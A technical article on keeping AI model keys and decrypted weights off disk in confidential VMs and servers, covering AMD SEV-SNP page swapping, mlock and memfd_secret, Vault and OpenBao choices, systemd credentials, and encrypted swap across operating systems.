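AMD warns in its guidance for developers that a host able to read a guest's encrypted memory may still deduce something about the guest's data or activity. For example, if a 16-byte block at one address has the same ciphertext at two different times, it held the same data both times. Recent AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the host, and a guest's owner can require this at launch.

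### AMD's commands for swapping pages out and in

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes the current version of these commands. They run on a small security processor next to the main cores, which has access to the guest's keys. To swap out a page of data, the firmware does the following:

1. It checks that the page belongs to this guest and that the host has frozen it, so that nobody can change it during the copy.
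2. It decrypts the page with the guest's memory key and encrypts it again with a second key, the offline encryption key. This encryption doesn't depend on the physical address.
3. It increases a counter and uses the new value in the encryption, so no two swapped pages use the same value. If the counter is about to overflow, it refuses the command.
4. It writes the ciphertext to a page that the host can read and copy to disk.
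5. It writes a 64-byte metadata entry to a page that the host can't change. The entry contains the counter value, an authentication tag, the page's address within the guest and a flag that marks the entry as valid.

To bring the page back, the firmware decrypts the ciphertext and compares its authentication tag with the one in the entry. The check fails if the host has altered the page or supplied an older copy, because the older copy's tag belongs to an earlier entry. The firmware then clears the valid flag, so the host can't restore from the same entry twice, and places the data at its old address within the guest, though the physical address can be different.

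The metadata takes up memory too. A 4 KiB metadata page holds 64 entries, so swapping out the 130.4 GiB of weights from the earlier example would require about 2 GiB of metadata with 4 KiB pages, or about 4 MiB with 2 MiB pages, which the commands also accept. The host can swap out metadata pages as well. Each swapped-out metadata page then has an entry in another metadata page, and the last entry can go in the guest's context, an encrypted record that the firmware keeps for each VM.

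AMD designed the commands for live migration as well as for memory shortages. If a provider moves a VM without the guest's help, the hypervisor swaps out every page, including the model key and all the weights in main memory. A migration agent, which is itself a confidential VM, receives the guest's context over an encrypted channel and sends it to the new machine. Anyone who verifies a VM's attestation should therefore check its agent too. A VM that starts without an agent can't be exported, so when it ends, the offline key and any swapped pages left on the host's disk should become useless.

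The owner of a confidential VM sets its policy at launch, and nobody can change it while the VM is running. If the policy allows debugging, the host can ask the firmware to decrypt the VM's memory pages. The attestation report includes the policy, so a key service can refuse to release a model key to a VM that allows debugging.

With newer firmware, the owner can also set a policy bit called PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE, which, judging by its name, forbids the firmware's swap commands for that guest. A VM that sets the bit fails to start on a machine that doesn't support it. *Add known supported SEV-SNP policy bits* (Lendacky, 2025) made KVM accept the bit, and its companion patch, *Add an API to return the supported SEV-SNP policy bits*, offers it only with firmware version 1.58 or later. A pull request for Linux 6.19 includes both patches.

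Neither patch gives a reason why an owner would forbid swapping that is already encrypted and authenticated. One plausible reason is that the host can choose the address at which a page returns to memory. The same data encrypts differently at each address, so a host that can read encrypted memory gets more ciphertexts to compare.

*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) included page swapping in a mathematical model of the firmware's interface and tested properties such as secrecy and freshness. The main weakness it identified was in the messages between a guest and the firmware, rather than in page swapping. These messages aren't tied to a particular machine, and an attacker could exploit this to undermine attestation reports.

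### Private memory in Linux today

Linux now keeps private memory in guest_memfd, a kernel object that resembles a tmpfs file but cannot be swapped out. A comment in the July 2023 patch that proposed it describes the memory as unevictable, with no storage to write it back to. Linux Plumbers Conference's *guest_memfd HugeTLB support update* (2026) explains that the kernel tracks whether each page is private or shared, and that a guest can request to convert a page from one to the other. If a program on the host tries to access a private page, the kernel stops it with an error.

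LWN reported from the 2025 Linux memory-management summit that a host could neither swap out private memory nor move it to another physical address. The restriction on moving it may soon change. *folio migration for non-confidential VMs* (Garg, July 2026) proposes letting the kernel move the guest_memfd pages of ordinary VMs. The patches also prepare for moving the pages of confidential VMs, but that would have to wait until Linux can have the firmware copy them.

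Swapping looks much less likely. In the June 2026 discussion of an earlier version, a KVM developer accepted moving pages but was "dead set against" letting the host swap them out according to how recently the guest had used them. The developer argued that guest_memfd exists to serve guests first, and that a host defeats that purpose if it reclaims a guest's memory. A reviewer of the same patches asked that movable pages remain unevictable. Lutomirski quoted a description of swapping under TDX as theoretically possible, but another participant doubted that it would happen soon, if ever.

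A current Linux host keeps a confidential VM's private memory out of its swap area, but it can swap out the VM's shared pages if ordinary memory backs them. Those pages include bounce buffers, which the host can also read directly. A guest that passes plaintext through a bounce buffer may therefore leave one copy on its virtual disk and another in the host's swap.

### How Intel SGX pages memory out safely

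With Intel's older SGX technology, an untrusted operating system can swap protected memory without learning or changing its contents. SGX protects part of a single program, called an enclave, rather than a whole VM. Early SGX processors reserved 128 MB of memory for enclaves, of which about 93 MB was available for their pages. Larger enclaves could run only if the operating system regularly moved pages out.

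The operating system first has the processor block new access to the page, and makes every core flush its old address translations. The processor's EWB instruction then encrypts the page, computes an authentication tag over its contents and metadata, and writes the encrypted page and tag to ordinary memory. The operating system can then write them to disk.

EWB also gives each evicted page a version number. The tag authenticates this number, and the processor stores a copy of it in a protected page called a version array. When the operating system reloads the page, the processor checks the tag and compares the version with its stored copy. It then clears the stored number. An old copy of the page has a valid tag but the wrong version, so the processor rejects it.

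Each version number takes 8 bytes, so one 4 KiB version array can cover 512 pages, or 2 MiB of enclave memory. The operating system can also evict a version array, as long as another array holds its version number.

A guest that encrypts its own swap doesn't automatically get these checks. Plain dm-crypt, like BitLocker, accepts altered blocks. Adding dm-integrity, which stores a tag for each sector, lets the guest detect changes. But the host can still save an old sector with its tag and return both later. The guest will accept them because it has no separate record of which version is current.

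| Method | What the host stores | Detects changed data | Detects an old copy | Used by Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest swap without encryption | Plaintext | No | No | Yes |
| Guest swap on dm-crypt | Ciphertext | No | No | Yes |
| Guest swap on dm-crypt with dm-integrity | Ciphertext | Yes | No | Yes |
| AMD's swap commands | Ciphertext | Yes | Yes | No |
| SGX paging | Ciphertext | Yes | Yes | Yes |

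None of these methods hides which pages move, or when. In 2015, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft recovered text and the outlines of images from protected programs by watching only which pages the programs accessed. A language model could leak prompts in a similar way, because it looks up each token (a word or part of one) in a table with one row per token. If each row holds 8,192 two-byte numbers, it takes up 16 KiB, or four pages. If the guest swapped out this table, a host that knew the table's layout could infer much of a prompt from the order in which the guest read the pages back, even though every page was encrypted.

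This kind of observation reveals less about the weights and the model key. A server reads most of its weights in the same order for every prompt, and knowing when it reads the page with the key doesn't reveal the key.

### Azure's temporary disk

Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* explains that some VM sizes include a temporary disk for short-lived data such as logs and page files (the Windows term for swap files). It warns that data on this disk "may be accessible to the host" unless customers opt in to encrypting it.

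Azure customers can encrypt a confidential VM's temporary disk in two steps, according to *Confidential Temp Disk Encryption for Confidential VMs in Public Preview* (KartikPrabhu, 2023). They must first choose confidential encryption for the operating system's disk when creating the VM. This encryption is also optional and can make the VM take longer to create. They then install the Azure Disk Encryption extension, which encrypts the temporary disk from inside the VM with a symmetric key.

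A customer who creates a confidential VM without encrypting the operating-system disk can't add the encryption later and must create a new VM, according to a July 2025 version of Microsoft's *Azure confidential virtual machines FAQ*. The FAQ also says the processor's protection covers the Windows page file, but only if the file is on the encrypted operating-system disk. In that case, the protection comes from the disk encryption, not the processor.

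A customer can therefore keep the page file from the host by encrypting the temporary disk, moving the page file to the encrypted system disk, or choosing a VM size without a temporary disk, such as the DCasv5 series instead of the DCadsv5 series. The last option helps only if the customer also encrypts the system disk.

Additional data disks need their own encryption, which Microsoft recommends setting up inside the guest with BitLocker or dm-crypt. If a server decrypts a model to a file on an unencrypted data disk, ordinary writeback exposes the whole model to the host, even if the page file is safe.

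### Hibernation and suspension at cloud providers

Amazon and Google handle this risk by not saving the memory of confidential VMs. According to their documentation as of 2025, Amazon EC2 did not support hibernation for VMs with SEV-SNP turned on, and Google did not support suspending Confidential VMs.

With EC2 hibernation, the guest's operating system writes the memory image to storage from inside the trusted boundary, so a confidential VM would pass nearly all its memory to the host as plaintext. With Google's suspend feature, the host saves the VM's memory from outside that boundary and can't read the private part without help from the processor's firmware.

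Azure confidential VMs don't support live migration, and customers can't generate a host memory dump from them. They also don't support Azure Backup or Azure Site Recovery, which keep copies of a VM's disks. Without these services, there is one less common source of old disk copies, although the host could still make its own.

A provider's rule against hibernation may apply only to its own hibernation feature. Someone with root access inside the guest may still be able to start Linux's hibernation directly if the VM has enough swap. The hibernation image would then be on the virtual disk, even if the VM could never resume. The `nohibernate` boot option prevents this.

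### Scratch storage in Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs groups of containers inside confidential VMs. It builds on Kata Containers, which runs each group in its own VM instead of on the host's shared kernel. Containers often need scratch space for data that doesn't fit in memory, and a model server may use it for a downloaded model or a cache.

In *Trust No One*, a talk at the 2025 FOSDEM conference, Bombo described encrypted scratch storage for these VMs. The host creates an empty block device and attaches it to the VM. The Confidential Data Hub, a component inside the VM, then encrypts the device with dm-crypt, adds dm-integrity and creates a file system on it. Containers in the same VM can share files there, and the host stores only ciphertext.

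The order matters because a host that formatted the device itself could choose the encryption settings or leave the device unencrypted, with much the same result as the LUKS2 attack.

The host still tells the software in the VM which storage devices to mount and where, so a malicious host could ask for an unencrypted mount. Bombo identified this boundary between the host and the VM as the main challenge and proposed a security policy to guard it. The VM checks the host's requests against the policy and rejects a mount with the wrong encryption settings. This works only if the host can't replace the policy, so attestation has to cover it.

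Scratch storage is simpler to protect than persistent storage because nobody needs the data after the VM ends. If the VM keeps the encryption key only in private memory, nobody can decrypt the file left on the host once the VM is gone. Persistent storage needs a key that outlives the VM, which Bombo planned to get from a key broker service, but the final design was still open in early 2025.

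## What mlock guarantees and what it does not

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a program that holds a model key can use the system call mlock to ask the kernel not to swap out the pages that contain it. The call covers only the addresses the program specifies, so the kernel can still swap out copies of the key at other addresses. mlock also doesn't prevent the key from reaching disk in other ways, such as through hibernation.

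### What the kernel promises

According to the Linux manual page *mlock(2)*, a successful call guarantees that every page containing any part of the requested range is in physical memory and stays there until the program unlocks it. The kernel locks whole pages, so locking a 32-byte key locks the entire 4,096-byte page that contains it, or two pages if the key crosses a page boundary.

The lock ends when the program unlocks or unmaps the range, replaces itself with another program through execve, or exits. Locks do not stack, so one call to munlock cancels any number of earlier locks on the same page. If a program keeps two secrets on one page, unlocking the first when it is no longer needed also unlocks the second.

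A child process created with fork doesn't inherit its parent's locks. Parent and child share the same physical pages at first, and a shared page stays in memory as long as one of them has it locked. When either process writes to the page, the kernel gives them separate copies. So if the parent wipes the key, the child may keep the original page, which still contains the key but is no longer locked.

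A program can also call mlockall to lock its entire address space, including its code, stack, heap, libraries and mapped files. One flag covers everything already mapped, and another covers everything the program maps later. By default, the kernel loads all these pages into memory immediately. Since Linux 4.4, a program can instead ask the kernel to lock each page only on first use.

A process with the CAP_IPC_LOCK privilege can lock any amount of memory. Other processes are limited by RLIMIT_MEMLOCK, whose default has been 8 MiB since Linux 5.16 and was 64 KiB before that. Even the old limit allows 16 pages, which is plenty for a key if the program keeps track of every copy.

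### Other kinds of memory that never go to swap

| Method | What it keeps out of swap | Default limit | Effect of hibernation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlock | Chosen addresses in one process | 8 MiB per process | Saves the pages to disk |
| VirtualLock (Windows) | Chosen addresses in one process | Just under 50 pages per process | Saves the pages to disk |
| memfd_secret | A special memory area | Same limit as mlock | Cannot start while the area exists |
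| ramfs | Every file in the file system | None | Saves the files to disk |
| tmpfs with noswap | Every file in the file system | Half of physical memory | Saves the files to disk |

On Windows, VirtualLock works much like mlock. It locks whole pages, and a single call unlocks them no matter how many times the program locked them. The amount a process can lock depends on its minimum working set, which is the amount of memory Windows tries to keep available to the process. A program can request a larger minimum. Windows has no equivalent of mlockall, according to HashiCorp's *Vault configuration parameters*.

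Linux 5.14 introduced memfd_secret, which hides memory from most of the kernel and keeps it out of swap. Arch Linux's *memfd_secret(2)* explains that the kernel removes the pages from its own page tables and maps them only for processes that hold the area's file descriptor. It adds that a program can't pass pointers to this memory to system calls, which would prevent the kernel from reading a key from a network connection straight into the secret area. The program would have to receive the key in an ordinary buffer, copy it to the secret area and wipe the buffer, which must itself be locked until then.

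The kernel refuses to hibernate while any program has a secret area open. A model server could therefore open a single secret page to keep all of the machine's memory out of a hibernation image. But an unrelated program can also block hibernation this way without the user knowing why. ericonr (2021), in *memfd_secret() in 5.14*, asked whether there would be an easy way to find the program responsible. Another participant in that LWN discussion doubted that distributions could enable such a feature by default, but the kernel has enabled it by default since Linux 6.5.

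David Hildenbrand, a kernel developer, noted in the same discussion that memfd_secret doesn't protect against root on most machines. Root can read the memory by starting a second kernel on top of the running one or by triggering a crash dump. memfd_secret does stop simpler ways of reading the memory, and it prevents a buggy program from accidentally sending the secret somewhere.

The two file systems in the table suit keys that a program expects to find in a file. ramfs keeps files only in memory and has no size limit, so a program that writes too much to it can exhaust the machine's memory. The noswap option, available since Linux 6.4, gives tmpfs the same protection while keeping its size limit. Both protect only the file, so a program that reads the key into its heap must lock that copy separately.

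### Does locking keep a key off the disk?

The case for mlock as a complete defence depends on four premises:

1. The program has locked every copy of the key.
2. It locked each page before the key arrived there.
3. Every lock succeeded.
4. Swapping is the only way that memory reaches the disk.

If all four conditions hold, the key stays off the disk. The first is the hardest for a program to satisfy. Chow and colleagues followed a password through a web server and found six swappable copies in two different programs. Locking a single variable leaves copies like these unprotected.

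Languages that manage memory automatically make this harder. Go's garbage collector leaves objects on the heap where they are, but Go moves a program's stack when the stack needs to grow, and routine operations such as converting bytes to text make new copies, so locking one buffer is not enough. OpenBao's *mlock removal*, a proposal by a project that maintains a store for passwords and keys, quotes a warning that Go's collector can move and copy memory freely, which overstates what the collector does. The collectors in Java and .NET do move objects. Python's doesn't, but decoding a key from bytes to text makes a second copy.

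A program that calls mlockall at startup doesn't have to find and lock each copy of a key in its own memory, but the call doesn't cover other processes that handle the key. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secret store, runs its plugins as separate processes, and HashiCorp tells administrators to give each plugin its own permission to lock memory.

If a program receives a key and locks the page only later, the kernel may already have swapped the page out. mlock then brings the page back into memory, but the freed slot on disk still holds the key. The safe order is to allocate the buffer, lock it, receive the key, use it, wipe it and unlock it. Unlocking before wiping leaves a short period in which the kernel can swap out the key.

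A program that receives its key in an environment variable can't lock the memory before the key is in it, because the kernel puts the variable into the process's memory before the program's first instruction runs. The kernel is unlikely to evict a page it has just filled, so the delay does little harm. The larger danger is that the program copies the key to a locked buffer but leaves the original on its unlocked stack for weeks.

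Memory locks fail more often than one might expect. A proposed FreeBSD change, *rc.d script is missing mlock capabilities*, reports that the default user class couldn't lock memory, so Vault's master secret could end up in swap. Also, if a program calls mlockall for future memory as root and then switches to an ordinary user, later allocations fail once they reach that user's limit on locked memory.

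Programs handle a failed lock differently. If locking is enabled but fails, Vault refuses to start, and IBM's *Vault and mlock()* shows the resulting error, "Failed to lock memory: cannot allocate memory". The database NodeDB also tries to lock its 32-byte key, but if the system refuses, it logs a warning and continues. The reason given in a comment in NodeDB's *secure_mem.rs* is that the key could be swapped out only "under extreme memory pressure", but Linux may swap out idle pages well before that point. Refusing to start is safer for a model server, because an operator can easily miss a warning in a log.

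On many machines, memory locked with mlock can still be written to disk. Hibernation saves locked pages along with the rest of memory, and process checkpoints and core dumps can save them too. mlock also doesn't stop writeback, so if a program decrypts weights into a shared file mapping, locking the mapping doesn't keep them off the disk.

Inside a virtual machine, mlock keeps a page in the guest's physical memory, but the host can still swap that memory to disk, as it can any other program's. Confidential VMs on Linux currently avoid this only because the host can't swap out private memory.

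mlock is therefore a good defence against one route, provided that somebody wrote the program with it in mind. A small program in C that fetches a key into a locked page, never copies it and wipes it afterwards can satisfy the first three premises. The administrator has to deal with the fourth by disabling hibernation, core dumps and snapshots.

### Why the size of a key matters

Provos made two objections to mlock when he proposed encrypting swap instead. Developers would have to rewrite their programs, which might be impossible for old software and could require complicated analysis to find the confidential data. The system would also be unable to evict locked pages that were not in use, which could slow it down severely.

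The second objection is weak for a key. Locking 20 copies of the model key, each on a different page, would take up 80 KiB, less than a millionth of the memory on a 128 GiB server. Provos himself quotes Peter Gutmann, a researcher on data deletion, who thought that keeping data off disk was impractical in general but often worthwhile for encryption keys.

The first objection is harder to answer, because finding 20 copies of a small secret is no easier than finding 20 copies of a large one. Calling mlockall removes most of that work, but it also locks the rest of the process's memory, which brings back the second objection.

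### Locking a whole model

The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 130.4 GiB, or about 34 million pages. A server with 122 GiB available can't lock that much. The mlock call will fail, or the kernel will run out of memory while loading the pages and kill a process. On a server with 256 GiB, an administrator could raise the locked-memory limit and lock the whole model, leaving roughly 125 GiB for everything else.

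Locking the weights but not the key could make a leak of the key more likely. Locked weights leave the kernel fewer pages to evict, so when memory runs short it has to evict more of the unlocked ones. An idle, unlocked page with a copy of the model key would be an early candidate for swap. Anyone who locks the weights should therefore lock the key and its copies first.

A loader that decrypts one tensor at a time can avoid the problem by locking a single buffer and reusing it for each tensor. If it wipes the buffer before releasing the lock, the decrypted weights are never in swappable memory. The loader still needs a locked-memory limit much higher than 8 MiB, or the privilege to exceed it.

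### Memory pinned for the GPU

Programs that use GPUs often pin memory, which prevents the kernel from moving a page to another physical address or swapping it out. A GPU reads main memory by physical address, so a page has to stay at the same one during a transfer. mlock doesn't guarantee this. The kernel may move a locked page, for example to assemble a huge page from scattered small ones. The program isn't affected because the page's virtual address stays the same.

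Pinning protects only the pinned buffer, not other copies of the data. If a program sends weights to an NVIDIA GPU from its ordinary heap, the driver first copies them into its own pinned buffer. The originals stay in the heap, where the kernel can swap them out. A loader that decrypts directly into pinned memory avoids this exposed copy and usually transfers the data faster. The loader can't use memfd_secret for that memory because the kernel doesn't let drivers pin memfd_secret pages.

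Like pinned memory, the managed memory that replaces it in NVIDIA's confidential mode stays out of swap. Hibernation can still write both to disk, and a program should wipe the buffer before freeing it.

### Why Vault and OpenBao moved away from mlock

Vault used to depend on mlockall, which locked all the memory the process had or would later acquire, so the developers didn't have to find every copy of a secret that Go made. This worked until Vault gained integrated storage, which keeps its data in a local BoltDB database. BoltDB maps the entire database file into memory. With mlockall in force, the kernel loads the whole file as soon as BoltDB maps it and can't drop any of it. If the file is larger than the machine's memory, the kernel eventually kills Vault.

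The locked database contains only encrypted data, so loading it in full does not improve security. A model server that called mlockall and then mapped a 130 GiB file of encrypted weights would also load the whole file without any security benefit.

HashiCorp now strongly recommends turning mlock off for Vault with integrated storage, using the `disable_mlock` setting. It still advises against turning mlock off with other storage, unless the machine has no swap or its swap is encrypted. Vault used to lock memory by default. Since version 1.20, administrators who use integrated storage have had to set `disable_mlock` explicitly, according to HashiCorp's *Important changes* for that release.

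Containers have moved the advice further in the same direction. The October 2026 edition of HashiCorp's *Important changes* records that Vault 2.0.1 required its container to have the IPC_LOCK privilege, and that 2.0.2 dropped the requirement because many hardened platforms restrict added privileges. It advises administrators to set `disable_mlock` to true and run Vault on hosts where swap is disabled or encrypted. According to HashiCorp's *Vault on Kubernetes security considerations*, mlock can't succeed in the default image, and the standard installation package for Kubernetes turns it off by default.

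For an administrator who runs Vault on Kubernetes with an external database, the general guidance favours locking memory, but the default image makes that impossible. Disabling or encrypting swap on the host resolves the conflict.

OpenBao, which began as a copy of Vault's code, went further and removed mlock altogether. Its developers had already dropped every storage option except the integrated one. As the removal proposal pointed out, this left no production setup in which locking was advisable, even though OpenBao still turned it on by default. The proposal considered several alternatives:

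- OpenBao could lock pages only on first use and unlock the database's mapping immediately. This would have meant maintaining a modified copy of the database library for the sake of one line.
- It could move the database to a separate process, so that mlockall in the main process wouldn't affect it.
- In the long term, it could keep all secrets in a small protected region with its own memory allocator.

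The developers chose to remove mlock and left the second and third ideas for later, with no schedule. OpenBao's *Known issues* states that the project replaced mlock with cgroups, the Linux feature that limits the resources of a group of processes, before the general release of version 2.0.0. The service file that comes with OpenBao sets `MemorySwapMax=0`, which stops the kernel from swapping out any of the service's memory. Akamai's *Deploying OpenBao on a Linode Instance* shows this setting for version 2.2.0.

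OpenBao's proposal argued that such measures are at least as good as mlock and perhaps better, since the kernel can still drop rarely used parts of the program file from memory. The argument is strong if swap is the only concern. The limit covers every copy of a secret in every process of the service, including copies in child processes and environment variables, and it applies before the program starts. It also doesn't require rewriting the program, which answers Provos's first objection.

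With mlock, OpenBao could detect that it had no protection and refuse to run, but a cgroup limit depends on whoever starts the service. If an administrator launches OpenBao by hand, or writes a new service file without the limit, the server runs with no error message and its secrets can go to swap. The limit also doesn't exist on Windows or macOS, although OpenBao never locked memory there either.

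OpenBao and Vault disagree less than their decisions suggest. Both advise against using mlock with the storage that OpenBao requires, and both leave the protection to the operating system's configuration. The idea predates both decisions. In May 2015, Vault developer armon (2015) told a user who couldn't lock memory that a system with swapping disabled should never swap to disk anyway.

### How systemd keeps credentials out of swap

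The service manager systemd can protect a key while passing it to a program. An administrator lists the key as a credential in the service's configuration. When the service starts, systemd puts the key in a file that only the service's user can read and gives the service the path of the file's directory in an environment variable. It removes the file when the service stops.

These credential files are kept in memory that the kernel can't swap out, on ramfs if permissions allow it. For credentials passed to the whole system, systemd's *import creds* code puts plaintext ones on ramfs where it is available and encrypted ones on an ordinary tmpfs, since only ciphertext could reach the disk from there.

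A service's credentials can total at most 1 MB, which is more than enough for model keys but far too small for weights. A server such as vLLM, which accepts the path of a key file, could read its key from this directory without code changes. In a confidential VM, the program that completes attestation could pass the key to systemd through a local socket. systemd can also accept credentials from the hypervisor, but a model key shouldn't arrive that way in plaintext, because that would expose it to the host.

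A credential file is better than an environment variable because child processes don't inherit it and the kernel checks permissions each time a program opens it. But once the server has read the file, its copy of the key is in ordinary heap memory. To keep that copy out of swap, either the server has to lock it or the administrator has to add a swap limit to the service.

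## Encrypted swap and the lifetime of its key

An operating system can also encrypt each page before writing it to swap. Programs need no changes, and the encryption covers copies of a model key that nobody thought to lock in memory. But the kernel then needs its own swap key, and anyone who obtains that key can read the swap area, so the protection depends on who can use the key and how long it exists.

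### Provos's two requirements

Users expect a program's confidential data to disappear when the program ends. To make swap behave that way, Provos set two requirements in the paper that introduced OpenBSD's swap encryption:

- Once a program no longer refers to a page in swap, the key for that page must be irretrievably lost within a chosen period, t_R.
- Only the pager, the part of the kernel that moves pages between memory and swap, may be able to decrypt them.

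Swapping to an ordinary encrypted volume meets neither requirement. The volume's key has to survive a restart so that files stay readable, and anyone who obtains that key can decrypt a page that a program stopped using a year ago. The volume also decrypts data for any program with the right permissions, so root can read the whole swap file in plaintext, including slots the kernel has freed.

Nobody needs a swapped page after its program has ended, so its key can be discarded, whereas losing the key to a file is usually a serious loss. Provos therefore proposed random keys that exist only in memory and are unrelated to any password or to each other. Ideally, t_R, the time between a program's last use of a page and the page becoming unreadable, would be zero. Provos thought achieving this would be too slow in practice and accepted a longer period.

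### One key for every 512 KB

OpenBSD divides the swap area into sections of 512 KB, or 128 pages, and gives each section its own key:

1. When the kernel first writes a page to a section, it makes a random 128-bit key for that section.
2. It encrypts a copy of the page with the key, writes the copy to disk and adds one to the section's reference count, the number of its pages still in use.
3. If a program needs the page again, the kernel reads it back and decrypts it.
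4. When the kernel frees the page's slot, it subtracts one from the count.
5. When the count reaches zero, the kernel erases the key, which makes everything in the section unreadable without writing to the disk.

The keys are in kernel memory that never goes to swap. For a swap area of 256 MB they took up 14 KB.

The scheme's weakness is that the kernel must keep a section's encryption key while any page in that section is in use. Suppose the kernel swaps out the page with the model key, and the server later reads it back and wipes the key from memory. The kernel can then free the slot, but the old copy on disk stays decryptable while any other page in the section is in use. If each of a section's 128 pages independently had a 99% chance of being free, all of them would be free only 28% of the time. The chance is probably higher when a program exits, because neighbouring slots often belong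 to the same program, but it is lower while a server runs for months with many idle pages in swap.

Provos planned to solve this by giving keys an expiry time. At time t_R after the first page in a section became free, the kernel would re-encrypt the pages still in use with a new key and erase the old one. The sections are small so that this would never involve more than 127 pages. But he had not implemented re-encryption when he published the paper, so the only limit he could guarantee for t_R was the machine's uptime.

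In OpenBSD's *uvm_swap_encrypt.h* (2024), the record for each key still contains only the key and its reference count, with no expiry time. The companion file *uvm_swap_encrypt.c* (2021) erases the key with a clearing function that the compiler is not allowed to remove. If the kernel has just used the key, the code also clears the key schedule, which a memory search could find.

### What encryption cost in 2000 and what it costs now

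Provos ran his tests on a 333 MHz Celeron with 128 MB of memory. A program that filled 200 MB of memory and read it back in order took about 14% longer with encrypted swap. A version that only wrote to memory took 26 to 36% longer.

Provos attributed the overhead of encrypted writes to memory use. The kernel can't encrypt a page in place, because a program may still access it, so it needs another page for the ciphertext. Allocating that page when memory is already short causes more swapping. The processor also encrypted only 8.9 MB per second, barely more than the 7.5 MB per second that the disk could write.

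He also timed a program that enlarged and rotated an image:

| Enlargement | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30× | 49 s | 49 s |
| 2.35× | 145 s | 147 s |
| 2.40× | 169 s | 180 s |
| 2.50× | 179 s | 276 s |

Provos concluded that the overhead was tolerable. The first three rows support him, but in the last one the program took 54% longer.

Processors now have AES instructions, so encryption takes very little time. According to *Faster AES-XTS on modern x86_64 CPUs*, a set of Linux patches from 2024, a single thread encrypts 4,096-byte blocks at 10,868 MB per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and 12,176 MB per second on an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor. At the AMD speed, encrypting a page takes about 0.4 microseconds, compared with 440 on Provos's machine. Encrypting the 16.4 GiB of swapped pages from the earlier example would take about 1.6 seconds of processor time,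 while the SSD needs about nine seconds to write them. Biggers (2025) estimated that all the cores of an Intel Emerald Rapids processor together could encrypt at least 110 GB per second with 128-bit keys.

dm-crypt can keep up with fast disks on large transfers. In Red Hat's *fio striped aio*, a test with four NVMe SSDs, random reads of 64 KB ran at 12.2 GiB per second both with and without dm-crypt, and encryption used about 10% of the processors' time.

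Small requests are slower. In a 2020 test quoted in *device mapper changes for 5.9*, an NVMe drive handled 4 KiB requests at 2,159 MiB per second without encryption and 1,256 with dm-crypt's default settings, a drop of 42%. Most of the added time went on passing each request between kernel threads rather than on encryption. When dm-crypt skipped its queue for writes, the speed rose to 1,703 MiB per second, 21% below the bare drive. Linux has had an option for this, `no-write-workqueue`, since version 5.9. Swap often moves single 4 KiB pages, so this test is closer to swapping than Red Hat's.

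Speed is a weak reason to leave swap unencrypted on current hardware. Encryption doesn't slow a server that doesn't swap, and a server that swaps heavily is slow with or without it.

### Random keys on Linux and IBM mainframes

On Linux, administrators usually encrypt swap with dm-crypt and a new random key at each boot. They add a line to /etc/crypttab that identifies the partition, gives /dev/urandom (the kernel's source of random bytes) as the key file and sets the `swap` option. According to systemd's *crypttab* manual, the machine then sets up the encryption during startup and formats the encrypted device as swap. The key exists only in memory, and only "encrypted, inaccessible data" remains after shutdown, according to ArchWiki.

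According to the manual, this destroys the partition's contents at every boot. If the line points to the wrong partition, the files on that partition are lost, so the administrator should use an identifier that stays the same when disks change order.

This arrangement meets Provos's time limit only in the weak form he achieved, where t_R is at most the system's uptime. A single key covers the whole swap area, and the kernel doesn't erase it when programs exit. Decryption also isn't restricted to the pager, because root can read the decrypted swap area through the device that dm-crypt creates under /dev/mapper.

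IBM's mainframes can keep the raw swap key out of Linux's memory as well. IBM's *Setting up an encrypted swap disk* describes using a "protected key", which Linux holds only in encrypted form. The processor can use it to encrypt data without revealing the raw key to Linux. At startup, a driver makes a random protected key, and dm-crypt uses it for swap. An intruder who copies the kernel's memory gets no usable key, though root can still read the decrypted device.

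IBM warns against encrypting swap with a random protected key in a guest that might move to another machine or in a system that might suspend and resume. A protected key works only with a secret in the hardware or firmware that made it. If that secret changes, Linux can't read back the pages it swapped out, because it has no other copy of the key.

### What other systems do by default

OpenBSD offered swap encryption as an option for several years before turning it on by default on 26 March 2005, according to *encrypted swap roundup* (okan, 2005).

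NetBSD added swap encryption much later, using a separate 256-bit AES key for each swap device. riastradh (2020), who made the change, wrote in *CVS commit* that the project should have done it "decades ago". NetBSD has encrypted swap by default since riastradh changed the setting in June 2021.

NetBSD makes the key only when it first has to write a page to swap. NetBSD's *FYI* (2020) explains that the older method, a separate encrypted disk with a random key, made its key early in startup, before the system had loaded the random seed saved on disk. A key made too early may be easier to guess. This risk is greater in a confidential VM, because the host controls many of the events from which a kernel gathers randomness, such as disk and network timings. The guest therefore needs another source, such as the processor's random-number instruction.

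NetBSD's swap encryption does not cover crash dumps, the copies of memory that the system saves when its kernel fails. These dumps are in plaintext and can go to the same partition as swap. A full dump includes kernel memory, so it would probably contain the swap key too.

Root could originally turn off NetBSD's swap encryption at any time, and pages swapped out afterwards would go to disk in plaintext. A reply on NetBSD's mailing list raised this as a risk on a compromised machine and suggested locking the setting. *PR/60084 CVS commit* (Yamamoto, 2026) has since blocked changes to the setting while any swap is in use, though its stated purpose was to simplify the code. An intruder with root access could presumably still turn encryption off by removing the swap device first.

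macOS always encrypts swap, according to Apple's *What is secure virtual memory on Mac?*. An older version of the kernel source, Apple's *vm_compressor_backing_store.c*, makes a pair of random 256-bit keys when the system first swaps and uses them for all its swap files. The code is included only if Apple sets a build option, so it doesn't show how current Macs do it.

Windows can encrypt its page file with a temporary key, but this is off by default in Windows 11, according to the tutorial *Enable or Disable Virtual Memory Paging File Encryption in Windows 11*. Microsoft introduced the feature in Windows Vista and stated that guessing the key was the only way to recover the page file's contents after a shutdown or crash (Microsoft, 2007). The feature does not cover the hibernation file.

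Most Windows machines that encrypt their page file use BitLocker, whose key is persistent. Microsoft explains that when an administrator turns BitLocker on, Windows normally restricts the page file to the encrypted system disk, since it might otherwise move to an unencrypted disk with more space. Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs* states that many new PCs turn on BitLocker automatically and that version 24H2 relaxed the hardware requirements. But the protection takes effect only after someone signs in with a Microsoft or organisational account. A machine with only local accounts keeps its page file in plaintext unless someone sets up encryption by hand.

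| System | Encrypted by default? | What one key covers | When the key disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Yes | A 512 KB section | When no page in the section is in use, or at shutdown |
| NetBSD | Yes | A swap device | When root removes the device, or at shutdown |
| macOS | Yes | All swap files, in the older source | At shutdown |
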